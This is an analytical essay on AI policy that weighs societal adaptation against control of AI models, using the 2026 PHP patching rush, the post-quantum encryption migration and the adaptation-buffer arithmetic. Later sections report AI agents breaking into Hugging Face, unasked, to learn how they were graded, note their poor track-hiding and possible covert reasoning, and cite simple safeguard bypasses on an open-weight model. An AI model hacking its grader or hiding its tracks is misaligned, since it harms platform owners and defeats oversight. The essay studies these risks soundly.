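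This count is far from complete. It covers one institute, one office and one foundation, and leaves out the American, Chinese and other governments, most charities and the safety teams inside AI companies. It also omits the spending most likely to count as adaptation. Hospitals' backup systems, banks' fraud departments and disease surveillance all reduce the harm that AI could do, but their budgets aren't labelled as AI spending. Climate accounts have the same gap. A count of programmes with "AI" in their name will therefore show a tilt towards models even where none exists.

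Some governments have also resisted controlling models. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the American vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A voluntary promise to hire an auditor is a weak form of control at the source. The same government signed an order in June 2026 to strengthen cybersecurity and protect critical infrastructure, according to *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (White House, 2026). On paper, at least, Washington has been as willing to order adaptation as control.

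The EU's Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, widened the AI Office's powers (CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026)). But the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, which cover sensitive uses such as recruitment, to 2027 and 2028, according to OPI, the Greek copyright organisation. The rules on models kept their original date. This fits Bernardi and colleagues' description fairly well, although companies' opposition and unfinished technical standards could explain the delay without any preference for controlling models.

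Spending on both sides is tiny compared with investment in the industry it is meant to make safe. AISI's starting budget and the AI Office's budget total about $190 million, while American investment in advanced AI runs to hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Even if both budgets were spent in a single year, they would equal less than 0.1% of that investment.

Budgets are also a poor guide to how much control there is. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million, about 13 times the AI Office's budget. That risk may make the company spend heavily on testing its models, but public accounts would not show that spending. Counting it would probably make the tilt towards models look much larger, though the tilt might disappear if we also counted ordinary cybersecurity and public health spending. So there is moderate evidence that specialised AI safety bodies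 concentrate on models, but very little evidence about AI policy as a whole.

### Resilience as a national advantage

Adaptation may compete for governments' attention with the development of AI as well as with its control. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), published in July by the American research organisation RAND, argues that governments see AI mainly as a race to build the most advanced systems, and so overlook the advantage a country could gain by coping better with the damage AI does.

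The argument starts from sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". In a system with many interacting parts and little slack, failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, so some accidents are inevitable however good the safety devices are. Companies are now putting AI agents into systems like these. Jackson cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of firms already using AI, in which almost a quarter used agents at least moderately but only one in five had a mature way of governing them. He therefore expects a steady stream of accidents, most far short of catastrophe, whose costs reduce the benefits of AI.

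What matters for a country is then the benefit that remains after these costs, added up over many years. Jackson compares two countries. One gets advanced AI first. The other gets it later but has prepared better, so that its costs are 5% lower. He draws the result as a chart without giving numbers, but the arithmetic is simple. If AI brings each country a benefit of *B* a year, costs the leader *C* a year, and reaches the second country *T* years late, the second country catches up after

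*T* × (*B* − 0.95*C*) ÷ 0.05*C* years

Suppose the benefit is 100 a year and the delay is two years:

| Leader's yearly cost | Leader's net gain | Follower's net gain | Follower catches up after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 52.5 | 42 years |
| 90 | 10 | 14.5 | 6.4 years |
| 103 | −3 | 2.15 | Ahead from the start |

Small improvements in resilience matter a great deal when AI does almost as much damage as good, but very little when it does half as much damage as good. Jackson similarly says that resilience is worth more as AI risk becomes more severe and spreads more easily. The 5% and the constant yearly cost are both assumptions, though. The example also leaves out the cost of the second country's preparations. If they cost more than 4.5 a year in the middle row, that country would never catch up.

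Jackson examined how the main national strategies deal with resilience. The American AI Action Plan aims to gain an advantage through fast development and deployment. China's latest five-year plan includes a system for managing AI risks, and its AI+ policy calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The European Commission's approach strongly emphasises safety. None presents a country's ability to manage AI risk as an advantage over other countries, apart from an American aim to lead in evaluating the security risks of advanced models.

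This shows that governments justify adaptation as safety rather than strategy, which may matter when ministries compete for money. It doesn't show that they neglect adaptation, since early warning and emergency response are both forms of it. The evidence also suggests that Bernardi and colleagues' contrast is incomplete, because in American policy, at least, most of the money and attention goes to speeding up AI, and far less goes to either controlling models or adaptation.

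The measures Jackson proposes are mostly cheap and dull. A person who lets an AI agent manage their money should keep a second account that the agent can't reach. Firms can cap how many orders an agent places per hour, and power companies can keep manual controls working. Data centres need a way to stop one customer's AI without switching off everybody else's. Local officials should check in advance whether they can legally cut a data centre's power. For AI-assisted disease outbreaks and worker displacement, Jackson wants governments to treat existing kinds of programme as part of AI strategy. Many of these measures would also help against ordinary failures and natural epidemics, so they would be useful even if AI turned out to be harmless.

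Jackson also describes a reason for underinvestment that has nothing to do with voters. After the September 11 attacks, scholars worried that firms would not pay to protect themselves if a poorly protected partner could still pass the damage on to them. AI failures can spread between firms in the same way, so each firm has less reason to prepare. His paper argues for resilience but offers no spending data, so it does not show that there is a shortfall.

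### Do the same mechanisms operate in AI?

The explanations for neglected adaptation in other fields make predictions about AI, and some fit much better than others.

In Mani and Mukand's model, governments neglect goods when voters can learn little about the government's ability from the results. If no terrorist uses AI to build a weapon this year, a voter can't tell whether the models' safeguards worked, DNA screening worked or nobody tried. This applies to model controls as much as to adaptation. Some of the work on model controls is also hidden from voters. The AI Office keeps the reports it receives confidential, and ARI and its allies describe the American review of advanced models as a confidential process. Labels on AI content are much easier to see, and the Commission has designed three optional icons for them. Governments adopted labels despite doubts about their effect, which fits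 a bias towards visible measures, but labels are at least partly adaptation. This weak evidence suggests a tilt towards visible measures rather than towards controlling models.

In Bueno de Mesquita's model, voters prefer airport checkpoints to secret counterterrorism spending because they can't tell whether officials divert the secret money. The equivalent for AI would be voters who demand rules for models because they expect officials to waste resilience funds. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the sums involved are probably too small for most voters to have a view. AISI pays its Challenge Fund grants monthly in arrears against milestones, which makes diversion harder, but the public doesn't see this. If anything, distrust could hurt model controls more than resilience funding, because under the Accord the companies largely check themselves.

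Adaptation to AI has no common unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide, but models can be measured in some convenient ways. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, so a regulator can decide which companies to watch without estimating any harm. This threshold makes control easier to administer but doesn't measure what control achieves. Jackson's net benefit would be a common measure for adaptation and control if anyone could estimate it, but so far he can only show it in a diagram. There is no evidence that the lack of a common unit has moved money from adaptation to control.

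**Off-budget regulation** is the best fit. The AI Act and the Accord make companies pay for testing, documentation and auditors, and leave governments to pay for modest offices. But the EU also made companies pay for adaptation when it required them to mark and label content. The theory therefore predicts a shortage of measures that only a treasury can pay for, such as compensation for displaced workers or stronger public infrastructure. Comparing those measures with labelling rules would be a better test than comparing adaptation with control, but the ledger needed to do so is missing.

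Climate adaptation lacks an industry as large as clean energy to lobby for it. In AI, the lobbies favour adaptation over control. Companies that sell cybersecurity, fraud detection and content checks give parts of adaptation organised support, while binding controls on models threaten the largest technology companies. According to Soares, Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models, and X signed only the chapter on safety and security. After the EU announced a €890 million fine against Google under a different law, Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation.

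This is fairly strong evidence that industry and its allies in government resist binding control. It's weaker evidence about how much lobbying achieves, because an administration that thinks it is in a race with China might oppose strict rules without any lobbying. Industry does support some work on models. OpenAI paid for about a fifth of Britain's alignment grants, and companies signed the Accord. Industry mainly opposes rules that governments can enforce, so its pressure should push policy towards research, voluntary promises and adaptation. If adaptation is short of money despite this, the lack of a lobby for it explains less of the shortage in AI than in climate policy.

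Not every business group wants weaker enforcement. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology firms, complained that Europe stayed silent after an agent powered by OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

**Funding after crises.** Pandemic money follows outbreaks, but the AI Office had been planning to hire 53 more people since at least November 2025, to take on central enforcement of the Act (Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*). On 31 July 2026, days after the Hugging Face break-in became public, the Associated Press presented the 38 extra staff as Brussels' answer to a surge of AI risks (McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*). The crisis didn't create the request for staff, though it probably made it easier to announce and may make it easier to fund.

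Attention does seem to follow incidents. Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI told Soares that the Office could start with cyber risks, but warned it not to ignore biological and loss-of-control risks just because they had produced no visible "warning shot". Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* describes a similar scenario inside the American government, in which agencies use little AI for years and then adopt it in a rush after a crisis. It recommends preparing teams of experts whom the government could borrow. That scenario is a forecast, and hiring plans at one office are weak evidence of a wider pattern. The 2026 repairs to software and encryption are a far larger example of AI incidents redirecting money and effort, and most of that effort went into adaptation.

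## What did the 2026 rush to repair software and encryption show?

Cyber defence is the one field where people are already adapting to advanced AI on a large scale. AI models can find weaknesses that human experts missed, both in software and in the mathematics behind encryption. In late 2026, governments and companies had to repair several of these weaknesses in a hurry.

### The encryption that has to go

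Computers use *public-key cryptography* to agree on a secret key over an open connection, and to sign messages and software updates so that others can check who sent them. Most use RSA or elliptic-curve systems, which are secure only while certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve. A large quantum computer could solve those problems, though nobody has built one yet. *Post-quantum cryptography* relies on different problems, which researchers expect to be too hard for both quantum and ordinary computers. The US standards agency, NIST, published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024, one for agreeing on keys and two for signatures.

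Governments began the change early because spies can store encrypted messages now and read them once they can break the code. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, says adversaries are already doing this. The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple rule for when to worry:

years the data must stay secret + years needed to migrate > years until someone breaks the code

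Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for 15 years and needs five years to replace its encryption. The old encryption must then hold for 20 years. If someone can break it 12 years from now, even records the hospital sends today will become readable while they are still sensitive. So a discovery that brings that date closer matters even if nobody can use it yet.

The main American deadlines come from the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 22 June. The order moved up an earlier target of 2035, according to the law firm Skadden (2026).

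| Systems | What has to change | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US agencies' most important systems | Key agreement | End of 2030 |
| The same systems | Signatures | End of 2031 |
| US government contractors, under a rule not yet final | Compliance with federal cryptography standards | End of 2030 |
| New commercial products for US national security systems | Support for the new algorithms | From 2027 |
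| Britain's highest-priority systems | Migration | End of 2030 |

In 2024 the White House estimated that the federal migration would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, or roughly $650 million a year, excluding national security systems. The June order includes no dollar figure and applies "subject to the availability of appropriations", so Congress could leave agencies with deadlines but no money to meet them. Contractors would have to pay for their own changes, at least at first. This is adaptation through regulation, with the cost kept off the government's budget, which is rare in climate policy.

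The migration was further along than these dates suggest. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in December 2026 that post-quantum encryption already protected about 70% of the country's internet traffic. But traffic is the easy part, because people who use large online services and devices with automatic updates get the new encryption without doing anything. The figure is weak evidence about whether a water company's control system or a ministry's old database is protected. NIST has until the end of 2027 to complete a pilot migration of a selection of its own systems.

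### October: a flaw in most of the web

In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Two months later, researchers using OpenAI's technology found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites (AP, *Rush to Patch AI-Discovered Software Vulnerability that Could Impact 70% of Websites*, 2026). On 21 October, governments and companies around the world took websites offline (Scribner, *Black October*, 2026).

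On the evening of Monday, 26 October, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend American civilian networks, gave federal agencies until Thursday to install the repair. *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* (Greig, 2026) reported that it was unclear how many federal systems used PHP at all. An agency without a list of its software has to search for the flaw before it can fix it. Compiling such a list is a cheap, dull form of preparedness that voters never see.

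The preparedness paradox appeared within a week. Experts played down the danger because nobody had shown a working attack, and two security firms announced successful attacks and then withdrew the claims. By 27 October researchers had confirmed that attackers could exploit the flaws, but the security community was already under scrutiny because the threat had been slow to appear (Jones (2026), in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws*). Outsiders could not tell whether a quiet week meant that the repairs had worked or that the flaws were hard to exploit.

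### November: repairs that broke things

Between 11 and 17 November, faults hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA. The aviation fault stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the failures were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*).

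Only the NSA's outage has a reported connection to the October emergency. The agency said that an internal network for classified information went down during "scheduled routine maintenance". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and several sources who spoke to CBS News said that some systems had failed to restart after staff patched PHP. The disruption lasted three days, and the NSA closed its headquarters to most employees on the first evening, although a source said classified work continued (Matishak (2026), in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*). Matishak also reported that nobody had established whether AI or people had found the flaw that the NSA was repairing. AI had found the October flaws, so a link to AI is likely but not certain.

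Microsoft and Apple also traced their failures to changes they had made themselves, though Microsoft said that AI had no part in its outage. Any change to a working system can break it, and staff with days to install a patch can test it less than staff with months. Spending figures for cyber defence don't include the disruption from failed updates. A proper estimate of the marginal return on faster patching would subtract that disruption, but nobody seems to have made one.

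Slow patching is also risky. Google reported in November that attackers were using AI to study published repairs and work out the flaws behind them. Once a company releases a patch, every customer who hasn't installed it is in more danger.

### December: a warning without details

On 30 November, Anthropic published research on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. The company said the results had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in some of the replacements.

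Two days later, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their migration. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptography in current use. In a joint statement with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA said these advances did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies endorsed the call the same day in OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*.

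Some of the urgency predated the discoveries. Otto (2026) noted in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the NSA's advisory came a month before a 1 January deadline for national security systems.

Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was "new" and "valid", and separate from Anthropic's lattice research (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He did not expect criminals to be able to use it. Britain kept its timetable, but Whitehouse said organisations could no longer treat the dates as optional on the grounds that quantum computers might never arrive.

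On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the US government. Both withheld their methods. The new NIST standards do not share these weaknesses, and both companies moved their own migrations up from several years away to the first half of 2027.

The alarm led the companies to shift their plans by years, while Britain changed its tone but kept its dates. This is partly because a young technology company controls most of its own software, whereas a government depends on thousands of suppliers and on equipment that it can't easily replace.

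The companies also restricted access to their findings and strengthened the safeguards on their models so that the models wouldn't help others develop new attacks. These measures control the threat at its source and give defenders more time to adapt. Neither control nor adaptation would have achieved much alone. Safeguards on two companies' models can't stop a foreign laboratory from finding the same weaknesses, and a migration that takes years leaves systems exposed unless something delays the attackers.

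The defenders were also lucky in timing. They had spent a decade preparing for quantum computers, and much of that work protects against AI codebreaking too. In July, the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already choosing replacements (quoted in Willison, 2026). However, Anthropic's lattice results suggest that the replacements may need replacing one day. Systems with easily swapped algorithms would make the next migration cheaper, whatever prompts it.

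### The money beforehand

Governments prepared for this threat while it was invisible. NIST began its search for new algorithms in 2016, and the White House set the 2035 target in 2022, years before anybody could point to a broken code. This counts against the claim that governments ignore threats that voters can't see. But standards and deadlines cost little, and governments have done worse where preparation needs steady funding.

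CISA's budget was about $3 billion a year when the White House proposed in 2025 to cut it by nearly $500 million. The agency lost about a third of its staff that year, going from roughly 3,400 people to 2,400. A programme of cybersecurity grants for state and local governments, which Congress created in 2021, provided $1 billion over four years:

| Fiscal year | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
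| Grants, $ million | 200 | 400 | 300 | 100 |

The programme's legal authority ran out in September 2025, and Congress at first revived it only until the following January.

In April 2025, the non-profit MITRE warned that its government contract to run CVE, the public list of software flaws, was about to expire. Defenders everywhere use the list's numbers to confirm they are discussing the same flaw. CISA extended the contract for 11 months at the last moment. Eighteen months later, agencies were using CVE numbers to track the PHP repairs.

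The CISA cuts and the CVE scare are weak evidence that politicians underfund defences because voters can't easily see or judge them. The White House justified cutting CISA by accusing it of censorship over its work on election misinformation, so the agency became a target partly because some of its work was too visible to its opponents. The CVE scare looks more like poor contract management than a decision about priorities.

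Federal budgets are also a small part of total spending on information security. The research firm Gartner put worldwide spending at about $213 billion in 2025, some 70 times CISA's budget. In their December statement, the American agencies said companies in technology, finance, energy and health are responsible for providing secure services. NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed and calls for urgent investment in resilience.

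Voters don't choose a company's managers, so the election models can't explain why a company buys cheap technology. A simpler explanation is that customers and business partners bear much of the damage from a breach, so the company has too little incentive to prevent it. If that is the main problem, making companies pay for the harm they fail to prevent would help more than making public spending on defence more visible.

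The two companies that announced the weaknesses also build the models that found them, and dramatic discoveries advertise what those models can do. Outside cryptographers can't assess the danger while the details are secret. The NCSC's confirmation is some reassurance, though the agency learned of the discovery from the Americans. Both companies also committed to an expensive migration within months, which they would be unlikely to do for publicity. The threat is very probably real, but outsiders can't judge how much faster the rest of the world needs to move.

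### The year 2000 comparison

The year 2000 date problem is the closest precedent for a worldwide repair on a deadline. Programmers had stored years as two digits to save memory, so a computer might read "00" as 1900. The US Commerce Department estimated in 1999 that fixing this would cost American governments and businesses about $100 billion, less than a tenth of it federal money. Global estimates ran from $300 billion to $600 billion.

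Some systems failed, but there was no general breakdown. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave 154 of them the wrong estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

Some people later called the Y2K repairs a waste. The Australian economist John Quiggin pointed out that countries and small businesses that had prepared little also had few problems, and argued that for most systems it would have been cheaper to wait and fix whatever failed. Defenders of the repairs reply that less prepared countries relied less on computers and benefited from software that suppliers had already corrected for American and British customers. Both sides may be right, since early repairs to banks and power grids were probably worth far more than later repairs to equipment that hardly used dates.

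Waiting for failures is a much worse plan for encryption than it was for the date fault. A business whose payroll system failed in January 2000 could repair it and pay its staff a few days late. A government whose stored messages become readable can't make them secret again. Everyone also knew when the date fault would strike, whereas attackers can choose when to strike and look for systems that nobody has fixed.

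The case for patching immediately is less clear for ordinary software flaws, such as those in PHP, because a patch can cause an outage and some systems hold nothing worth stealing. An owner might reasonably take such a system offline and wait for a better-tested patch.

If the encryption migration succeeds, the public will see only its cost, as happened with the year 2000 repairs. But Anthropic and OpenAI could publish the weaknesses once the old systems are out of use, and cryptographers could then work out how soon an attacker might have exploited them. That would be much firmer evidence of the value of hurrying than anyone has for the year 2000 repairs.

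## How much of the AI effort should go to adaptation?

Anthropic and OpenAI kept their codebreaking methods secret, which gave other organisations time to replace their encryption. Researchers and AI companies disagree about whether this approach suits other AI dangers. Nobody has measured what the next dollar would achieve if spent on adaptation or on control, so they mostly argue about how fast AI will improve, how quickly dangerous abilities will spread and whether people could recover from the worst outcomes.

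### Resilience first

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, are prominent advocates of resilience. They call AI a "normal" technology, meaning that it will transform society only as fast as people and organisations can change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks and say that it "must become central". They also include work on the models in their portfolio, and accept that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time.

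Kapoor and Narayanan make a fuller case in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons, at great cost, because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck. The techniques are well known, and rival states can match the best models within months. A government that wanted to keep an AI capability scarce would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to companies' paid models, and perhaps eventually what researchers may publish. One discovery that made training much cheaper could still defeat these restrictions, leaving society with no other defences against the danger.

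The American government once tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it. Court rulings and later government decisions undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. In this case, control at the source would have weakened that defence.

Their other precedent is less reassuring. Programs that hunt for software flaws have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them, yet they became mainly defensive tools because defenders can test their own systems more thoroughly than outsiders can. But those programs mostly find flaws and leave a skilled person to build the attack, whereas the newest AI models can do both. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity.

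They also have an explanation for the neglect of resilience that doesn't depend on what voters can see. Resilience needs many people to act together. Congress has to provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals, schools and power companies have to change how they work. Restricting models may take only one order from the executive branch to a few companies, and it feels fair because those companies created the risk. If this is right, governments should readily adopt adaptation measures that a single office can order. The White House's encryption deadlines for federal agencies fit that prediction, though one case is weak evidence.

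### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, also doubts that restrictions can last, but she wants to use them while they do. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she distinguishes controlling the most advanced models of the day from controlling a fixed ability, such as helping a novice to hack a power grid. Few companies can train the most advanced models, because the work may take hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. But a fixed ability gets cheaper to reproduce every year, and one that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later.

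Toner uses the term *adaptation buffer* for the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability. During that time, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. They could use the time to help power and water companies rework their security, to build defensive software with the best models, or to stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic. Companies can lengthen the buffer by holding back open-weight versions of new models, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting dangerous capabilities before they appear.

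A simple sum shows how long society stays exposed:

months exposed = months needed to build defences − months of early access for defenders − open-weight lag

If the result is negative, the exposure is zero. "Early access" means access before the public release. The calculation assumes that attackers can't do much with a closed model that its owner monitors.

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind proprietary ones differ. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compared overall scores on 3 December and found that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a public proprietary model had reached 93 days earlier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at about four months in September. The lag is longer for hacking skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight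 model matched the scores of the leading proprietary models from six to seven months earlier.

These estimates do not cover how long defences take. The nine months and five months in the table are assumptions, as are the three months of early access.

| Months of exposure | 2-month lag | 3-month lag | 6.5-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defences take 9 months | 7 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Defenders get access 3 months early | 4 | 3 | 0 |
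| Defences take 5 months | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Early access and 5-month defences | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a three-month lag, neither early access nor faster work closes the gap alone, but together they do, with a month to spare.

The table includes a two-month column because the published lags probably overstate the buffer. Raschka counts 93 days to 3 December, but Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, only 64 days after the model it matched. Defenders have only until the weights are released. Epoch AI, the research group that published Barry's estimate, seems to overstate the lag in the same way. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count the six to seven months back from October, but the open-weight model, GLM-5.3, came out in August, so the lag on its release was more like four or five months.

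GLM-5.3 also provides the closest thing to a real test of the buffer. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, describes how the company first offered Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders because the model could build sophisticated attacks by itself. The defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Within five months, the Chinese company Zhipu AI had released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similar skills. The researchers could bypass its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. Anthropic was judging a competitor, but the US government's AI testing centre also rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

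Defenders did a lot with their buffer, but finding a flaw doesn't repair it, and a repair protects users only once they install it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, had GLM-5.3 work backwards from fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but had not yet sent to users. The model produced working attacks on six recent releases, and one of them cost about $1,000 in computing. The time needed for defence therefore includes the wait until users have the update.

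The sum leaves out the protection that defences usually give some people before they are complete, and the time that attackers need. *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026) notes that AI tools for tricking people have been available for a few years without transforming what attackers do. Exposure in the table therefore means the time people are at risk, whether or not they are attacked.

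Defence times also range from days for the PHP repair to years for the new encryption. Three extra months hardly matter when the work takes years. For defences that slow, the buffer has to start when the threat is forecast, as it did with quantum computers. Toner thinks the buffer has already started for models that can help novices make known pathogens, so work on the defences should be under way.

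### Harms that leave nobody to adapt

Toner's argument covers people misusing AI and explicitly excludes the risk of people losing control of AI systems. She argues that societies have long experience with dangerous tools in the wrong hands but none with machines smarter than people.

Adaptation depends on noticing damage, responding and doing better next time. There might not be a next time if an AI system could resist every attempt to shut it down. Adaptation would help more in Bernardi and colleagues' example, where people hand decisions to AI gradually, because they could still change course along the way.

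Many people who want to stop or slow AI development start from this danger. Sanders and Casar's proposed ban on superintelligence goes furthest. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a slower pace. In September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI was doing more and more of the work of building better AI, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could seize computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He believes that spending an extra year or two on making models behave as intended would greatly reduce the risk.

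Kapoor and Narayanan draw a different lesson from the same break-in, in which hundreds of agents hacked Hugging Face to find out how OpenAI was grading them. People discovered it while the agents were still bad at hiding their tracks and far from doing serious harm. Kapoor and Narayanan take this as support for their view that AI's dangers grow gradually, which would give society time to respond. They say that many AI safety researchers expect agents to learn to reason covertly, and then such warnings might stop. One discovered incident can't settle the disagreement, because nobody would know about the incidents that agents hid successfully.

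The two sides disagree less about what to do. Kapoor and Narayanan say that known precautions would have prevented the break-in, and they want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They also think further investment would achieve more in "AI control", which means confining and monitoring agents, than in trying to give them the right goals. Confining an agent inside the company that built it is control at the source. So even the leading advocates of resilience want more control at the source for this danger, alongside defences against the particular things a rogue agent might do.

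Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause because he thinks it is infeasible, does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and expects great benefits from the technology. He proposes a law based on five principles, which Parekh (2026) summarises in *AI*. Companies at the frontier would have to assess risks before training or using a model, accept outside testing, and give evaluators the access that employees have. They would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build its successor, and stop at set levels of ability until their safety work caught up. Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait of its own and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

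All five principles apply to AI companies, and none provides money for defences elsewhere. Amodei mainly wants the extra time for work on the models, though he also thinks the public needs longer to decide how to use AI. His plan would help adaptation only if hospitals, power companies and governments also used the time.

White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, reports that leaders of other AI companies backed Amodei's September call, while policymakers' reactions were mixed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race between companies is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when Amodei's company is winning. A binding law would answer part of that objection. American legislation has largely stalled, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*,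 reports that this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January.

### How AI differs from floods and pandemics

Floods and climate change are hard to control at the source because nobody can stop the rain and billions of people emit greenhouse gases. Only a handful of companies can train the most advanced AI models, so a government could inspect all of them for far less than it would cost to defend every hospital and power station. That makes control at the source more attractive for AI than for most hazards, at least while a danger exists only in the newest models. Delaying AI's benefits would be a larger drawback than the expense of inspections. Dario Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and people would also die if a slowdown held up medical research.

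Slowing the leading companies could also shrink the buffer. Suppose open-weight developers are three months behind and maintain their pace. If the leaders delay their next model by two months, the gap falls to one month, and defenders lose two months unless they can use the new model in the meantime. Anthropic's 14-day rule avoids some of this loss because it allows the model to be used for security work during the wait. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so a slowdown by American companies alone would have this problem. Amodei also wants to coordinate with China and keep the limits on chip exports.

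AI may progress fast enough that new dangers appear before defenders have dealt with earlier ones. If each defence takes nine months and a new dangerous ability appears every nine months, defenders can work on one at a time. If one appears every three months, they must work on three at once and need roughly three times as many people. Toner is pessimistic about society's chances if several threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval. Slower development would help by spreading the threats out.

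Unlike floods, attackers seek out weak defenses, as the terrorists who switch tactics do in Bueno de Mesquita's model. If banks need five months to build defenses and hospitals need fourteen, criminals can turn to the hospitals, which would stay exposed for eleven months with a three-month lag. Giving a few large technology companies early access does little for hospitals. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids as well.

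Attackers can switch models as easily as they switch targets. Saxe argues that they are unlikely to rely on closed models, where the company's staff can watch and block them, when they can strip the safety training from an open one. Strict limits on closed models would then mostly hurt defenders, so he would make those models widely available and monitor their use. His argument is strong against lasting restrictions by one company or country, but weaker against giving defenders a few months of early access, which only delays the tools for everyone else.

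A town can rebuild after a flood, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so developers have a reason to wait before releasing one. Suppose releasing a model's weights brings benefits worth 10, with a one-in-ten chance of also doing harm worth 200. Releasing it now is worth 10 − 20, or −10, on average. Suppose instead that the developer waits three months for tests that would reveal the harm, which reduces the value by 1, and then releases the model only if it is safe. That is worth 0.9 × 10 − 1, or 8. If the developer could withdraw a harmful model after losing only 5, immediate release would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5, or 8.5, which is slightly better than waiting. Irreversibility is therefore a good argument for delay when the developer will learn something from it.

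### When adaptation is worth the money

Control and adaptation complement each other when an ability is going to spread whatever anyone does. Delay can give defenders time they may need, but it only postpones the harm if they don't build defences. Hacking is the clearest case. At current lags, giving defenders early access and repairing flaws faster could plausibly close most of the gap, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window" for that reason. OpenAI has an interest in this view because it sells AI models to defenders, but some independent commentators hold a similar one. Lambert (2026), an advocate of open models, reexamined his position after the October emergency in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He took the strain on security teams as a sign that the system was working, though he expected the surge in newly found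 flaws to last a long time.

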